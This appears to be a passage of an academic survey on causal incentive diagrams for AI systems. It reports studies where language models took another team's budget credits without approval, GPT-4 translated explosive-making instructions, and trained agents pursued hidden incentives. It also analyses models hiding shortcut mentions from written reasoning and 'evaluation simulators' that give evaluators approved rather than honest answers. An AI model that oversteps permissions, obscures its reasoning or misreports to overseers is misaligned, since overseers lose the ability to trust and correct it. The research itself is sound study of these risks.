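Modularity assumes that we can change each variable's function without changing the others. This can fail even when we can set the variables themselves separately. In papers from 2001 and 2002, Nancy Cartwright argued that it often does. One of her examples is a carburettor, where fuel reaches a chamber by two routes and the chamber's shape affects how much each contributes. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one contribution also alters the other, although both are real causes.

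Daniel Hausman and Woodward defend the assumption, holding that separate equations should represent separate mechanisms, and that two mechanisms are separate only if something could in principle disrupt one and leave the other intact. If nothing could do this, the modeller has described one mechanism as two or left out something such as the chamber's shape.

This makes modularity more of a standard for good models than a general fact about systems. That standard does not help a designer who can only make changes that affect several functions at once. Suppose the speed of the recommender's feed determines both how much provocative posts agitate people and how readily agitated people click. Slowing the feed might reduce agitation to the level that neutral posts produce, but it would also lower the 0.8 click rate of agitated users. The overall click rate would then not be 0.32, which is the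 rate when only the function for mood changes. Adding speed to the model would show the problem, but the designer would still need a way to change mood alone.

### Better and worse variables

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. One criterion, shared with VanderWeele and others, is that interventions on a variable should be well defined, which counts against "agitated". Another is independent fixability, which requires that variables can be set independently of one another. This counts against including "agitated" alongside the emotions that make it up. Woodward has also argued that a good explanation describes the cause in just enough detail to account for the effect. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the light was red" explains its pecking better than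 "the light was scarlet". By the same reasoning, "agitated" would be the better variable if angry and anxious users clicked in the same way.

Work on causal abstraction, by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern among others, gives a more exact test of whether a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. We can intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then make the matching intervention in the coarse model. If both orders always give the same result, the coarse model is a faithful abstraction for those interventions. Total cholesterol passes this test for heart disease in the second version of the example but fails it in the first.

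How much the choice of variables matters depends on which interventions one includes. Even if the recommender's table combines anger and anxiety into one mood, it gives the right click rates for interventions that only change the posts, but it may give the wrong rates for interventions that set moods directly.

This helps more with the Q-learner than Woodward's criteria do. A programmer can unambiguously overwrite a stored estimate, so those criteria give little reason to reject the diagram that treats the estimate as the utility. But that diagram can't predict what the recommender would do after learning from users whose moods didn't react to posts unless it also represents the learning. Fidelity to interventions still does not by itself settle which variables to label as decisions and utilities.

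### Systems without a fixed graph

The incentive tests need a graph without cycles, but a recommender's posts affect users' moods, and the resulting clicks affect which posts it shows next. The usual solution is to give every variable a separate copy for each time step, so that all arrows run forwards in time. If posts and moods affect each other several times a day, daily steps are too long and the model will still contain a loop. Even with time steps, some variables can't be set independently. For example, a car can't be kept in one place for an hour while its speed is set to 50 kilometres per hour.

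Models with loops may have no solution or several. Suppose two friends are each agitated if and only if the other is. The equations allow both to be calm or both to be agitated. If instead one friend copies the other's mood, and the other always takes the opposite mood, no combination of moods satisfies the equations. Kenton and colleagues allow loops between mechanisms, where several solutions can represent several equilibria of a game, but not between ordinary variables. They cite White and Chalak's objection that without a unique solution, the value a variable would take under an intervention is ill defined. An instrumental control incentive on mood depends on the mood a user would have had with other posts, and that mood may not be unique for the friends in the first example.

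Relationships can also change over time. If users grew tired of provocative posts, the rate at which agitated users click on them might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Provocative posts would then earn 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27 clicks per user, and neutral posts would be the better choice. The graph would not show this change because its arrows would stay the same. New arrows can also appear. If the site added comments, one user's mood could affect what others read, and an earlier finding that the recommender had no incentive to influence some variable might no longer hold. A modeller can include a variable for the period or the site's design, but has to know which changes to expect.

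Finally, some variables exist only if certain events happen. If the first post drives a user away, that user's mood while reading the second post is undefined. We could add the value "did not read it", but we could not then set the mood to "calm" for someone who had left, so the model would violate independent fixability. A probability tree, which gives each possible sequence of events its own branch, can represent such cases, including systems in which X affects Y on one branch and Y affects X on another. But the incentive tests rely on paths through a single graph, so using a tree would require redefining the incentives and proving new tests for them.

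## Do trained AI systems act on the incentives a diagram shows?

The incentive definitions and their graphical tests concern optimal policies. Applying them to a trained system requires assuming that the system pursues the utility in the diagram and has learned how its actions affect that utility. A recommender that has not learned which posts attract clicks would have the same diagram as one that has. Theorists have proved what certain capable agents must have learned, and experimenters have tested whether a system's behaviour changes when they change what it could gain from an action.

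### What a robust agent must have learned

Many AI systems learn by trial and error without being given a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such a system must have learned one if it performs well under enough different interventions. They consider an agent that knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. If it follows the best possible policy under every intervention, we can use its decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility.

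The method is to vary the mix of interventions until the agent's decision changes. Suppose a system sees neither the posts nor the user, and earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the user is agitated. We set the posts to "provocative", which agitates 70% of users, and also force the user to be calm with probability r. The chance of agitation is then 0.7 × (1 − r). The best guess switches from "agitated" to "calm" when this chance falls to one half, at r = 2/7. An observer who knew nothing about users' moods could calculate the 0.7 from the 2/7.

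With neutral posts, "calm" is the best guess from the start, so we force agitation with probability r instead. The guess now switches at r = 0.375, which implies a 0.2 chance of agitation when we don't force it. Because the two figures differ, the posts must affect mood. If mood affected the posts instead, setting the posts would not change the chance of agitation.

The informal Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why the agent also needs to know about causes further upstream. To cope with changes to the causes of its utility, the agent has to know how they affect utility. To cope with changes to the causes of those causes, it has to know how those work too, and so on.

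The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must adapt to interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and its best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The result also fails in some finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the variance of utility but not its average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction gets the probabilities slightly wrong and may miss weak arrows.

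The theorem's most important condition is that the agent's decision must not influence its utility through the environment. Predicting a label satisfies this condition, but recommending posts doesn't, because posts affect users' moods, which affect clicks. The theorem therefore excludes every task in which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on something other than its utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) address this gap in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, with a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses its tools.

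### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goal and keeps the environment fixed. It shows that if an agent can reach a wide range of goals that take many steps, its policy encodes the probability that each action will lead from one state to another.

To extract these probabilities, they give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. For example, suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7, and the agent can aim for either "at most k successes in ten attempts" or "more than k". A capable agent should choose "more than six" when k is 6 (probability 0.65) and "at most seven" when k is 7 (probability 0.62). We can infer from this switch that the action succeeds about 70% of the time.

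Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in our estimate of it is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.022 for goals of 1,001 steps. Rare events are harder to recover because the error can exceed the probability being estimated. With p = 0.001, the same failure rate and goals of 101 steps, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times p. An agent may therefore be very capable without having learned about unlikely consequences of its actions.

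This guarantee requires a finite environment that the agent observes fully and whose probabilities never change. A recommender does not meet these conditions, because it cannot observe users' moods directly and users' tastes change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the conditions named in its title. Richens and colleagues tested agents that were less reliable than the theorem requires, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

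The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Our recommender, which chooses posts once to get one click, could have learned that provocative posts get clicks without learning why.

Even a general agent may lack some of the causal knowledge that incentive analysis uses. If two variables change in the same time step, the agent can plan well without knowing which affects the other. It needs to know only when someone intervenes on one of them. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem shows that a policy contains a model but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

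### Predicting decisions in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may be unable to predict what an agent will do after an intervention, even if it has a causal model, maximises a utility we can observe, and knows what its decisions do in the environment where we have watched it.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows the share of patients who end up healthy, and two causal models that the system might have learned:

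| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients with good blood pressure (40%) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original patients with poor blood pressure (60%) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All patients on the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All patients on the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happened to the original patients. They differ on how people with poor blood pressure would respond to each treatment if the second drug improved it. A system with the first model would choose treatment B for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose A. We can't tell from a system's past behaviour which model it has.

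We can sometimes rule out a decision if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Suppose someone keeps all the recommender's users calm. With neutral posts, 24% of users are normally calm and click, and we have no data on whether the 20% who are normally agitated would click if calm, so the click rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44. With provocative posts, 6% are normally calm and click and 70% are normally agitated, so the range is 0.06 to 0.76. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either kind of post. If both kinds of post normally left 95% of users calm, the ranges would be 0.285 to 0.335 for neutral posts and 0.19 to 0.24 for provocative ones, and we could be sure the recommender would not choose provocative posts.

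When we predicted earlier that a recommender with calm users would switch to neutral posts, we assumed that the noise is independent and that it is also independent in the recommender's own model. Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the ranges.

The bounds widen if we relax the assumptions. In the medical example, treatment B could be worse than A by at most 0.4 for the new patients. If the system's beliefs about the original patients might be slightly wrong, by 0.1 on a standard measure, this limit rises to about 0.55. If the system instead pursues its own notion of health, which is only certain to include 90% of healthy patients, the limit rises to 0.64. If we know nothing about how the system's goal relates to the one we observe, we can't rule anything out from its behaviour. The same is true if the system learns that something in its environment has changed but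 not how.

### Testing for hidden incentives and intentions

An early experiment showed that a system may act on an incentive that its designers thought they had excluded. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which one action gives up some reward now to increase the reward at the next step. An agent trained only for immediate reward should never take that action. But when the researchers added an outer loop that copied successful learners over unsuccessful ones, agents sometimes learned to take it. The outer loop selected for total performance, so it rewarded influence over later steps. A diagram of one decision and its immediate reward would not show this incentive. The recommender simulation described earlier came from the same project.

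Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. The test does not require knowing the agent's utility.

They first apply it to results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent trained on those levels still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained on levels with coins in different places changed course. A diagram that treats the coin as the utility correctly describes the reward both agents received in training, but it would mispredict the first agent's behaviour once the coin moved.

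The researchers then tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead.

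These are single transcripts without success rates, and one of them shows a problem with the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the test, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may have recognised what the text was about only when the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. In this it resembles the flashing banner, which broke Woodward's second condition because it drew attention to the link as well as agitating users.

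### Useful and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a larger experiment in which they varied whether an action was useful. They gave ten language models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can scale down the services and ask for an extension, or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

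Every task had eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The paper gives counts for the first and last rows of this table, and the others follow from its reported differences and total:

| Version | Is the shortcut allowed? | Is it useful? | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | 4 |
| Monitored | No | Yes | 6 |
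| Vague rules | Unclear | Yes | 14 |
| Success described as critical | No | Yes | 4 |
| Critical, with existential framing | No | Yes | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Yes | No | 1 |
| Official procedure blocked | No | Yes | 37 |

The comparison between the two versions that permit the shortcut is the closest to an incentive diagram. One version removes the arrow from the shortcut to success but still permits the shortcut, and its use falls from 17 runs to 1. If models took shortcuts only because they were available and allowed, we would expect similar numbers in both versions.

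The models did not use the shortcut in 193 of the 210 runs where it was both useful and permitted, but the official procedure worked nearly as well. Across all versions where the official procedure was open, models completed the task 98.9% of the time. As with the recommender's puzzles, an agent has no instrumental control incentive if it can do equally well another way.

Blocking the official procedure made the shortcut necessary, and the number of runs in which models used it rose to 37. A diagram in which completing the task was the only utility would predict the shortcut in every run where the model could carry it out, but most models still avoided it. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 may have learned to pursue following the rules as one of its goals, or it may not maximise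 any fixed utility, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The effect also varied by model and task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs with a shortcut, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task tend to be alike, so the 210 runs in each row provide less evidence than 210 independent runs would.

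Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83 of the 86 cases, the model appeared from the records to have taken the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, it tried the official procedure first. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. When the official procedure was blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem.

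Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, which suggests that stating an incentive in words is not the same as building it into the environment. Similarly, Su (2026) reports in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that promises and pressure in the prompt had no detectable effect on success across 240 runs with two language models. This is weak support, because an experiment this small could miss a moderate effect, and Su elsewhere describes the evidence as coming only from a simulation.

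A model may also fail to act on an incentive because it doesn't fully use its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) used simple subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then checked whether it used those abilities on a larger task. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did worse on the larger task than their estimated abilities allowed. Motivational prompts had only a moderate effect. An analyst who assumed optimal behaviour would have overestimated how strongly those models pursued the goals they were given.

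### A penalty on written reasoning

A mistake in training could also change a system's incentives. Suppose developers penalise a language model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally also penalise any mention of a shortcut in its written reasoning.

The mistake adds a path to the diagram from the written reasoning to the reward. The model could otherwise reduce the penalty only by changing what it does, but now it can also do so by changing what it writes, which makes an instrumental control incentive on the text possible. The graph doesn't show how the model would respond, since taking fewer shortcuts and mentioning fewer of them can both reduce the penalty. If the developers then saw fewer shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning, they couldn't tell from that alone whether it was taking fewer.

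### Honest answers and approved answers

A similar problem arises when developers reward a system for answers they judge to be correct. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study this problem for questions about a variable Y that the developers cannot observe, such as whether a piece of code contains a subtle fault. The diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward, because the developers can base their feedback only on what they observe.

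Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value of Y that the system itself considers most likely. They worry that a system will instead be an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, simulating the evaluator earns more reward than answering honestly. They prove that, in that case, every system that performs optimally under all changes to its environment will be a simulator.

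Their main result covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer judges every training example of code correctly but would miss some hidden faults in other code. An honest system and a simulator give the same answers in training and get the same reward. On code with a fault the engineer would miss, the honest system reports the fault and the simulator calls the code correct. If the training method does not favour either of two systems that do equally well in training, it may therefore produce the simulator.

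According to the paper's abstract, no method based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which assumes that training does not favour any of several equally successful systems. Real training methods may favour some solutions, such as simpler ones or ones closer to what the system had already learned. This could make either honesty or simulation more likely, and the theorem gives no probability for either. Developers might also look for evidence inside the system instead of relying on its answers.

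Several other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of them. The system is never mistaken about what it observes, and the evaluator's model of the world is correct. The result that learnable mistakes always lead to simulation also relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it applies only when an answer does not affect the reward by changing the environment. That condition can fail if people act on the answers, as investors might act on a prediction of bankruptcy.
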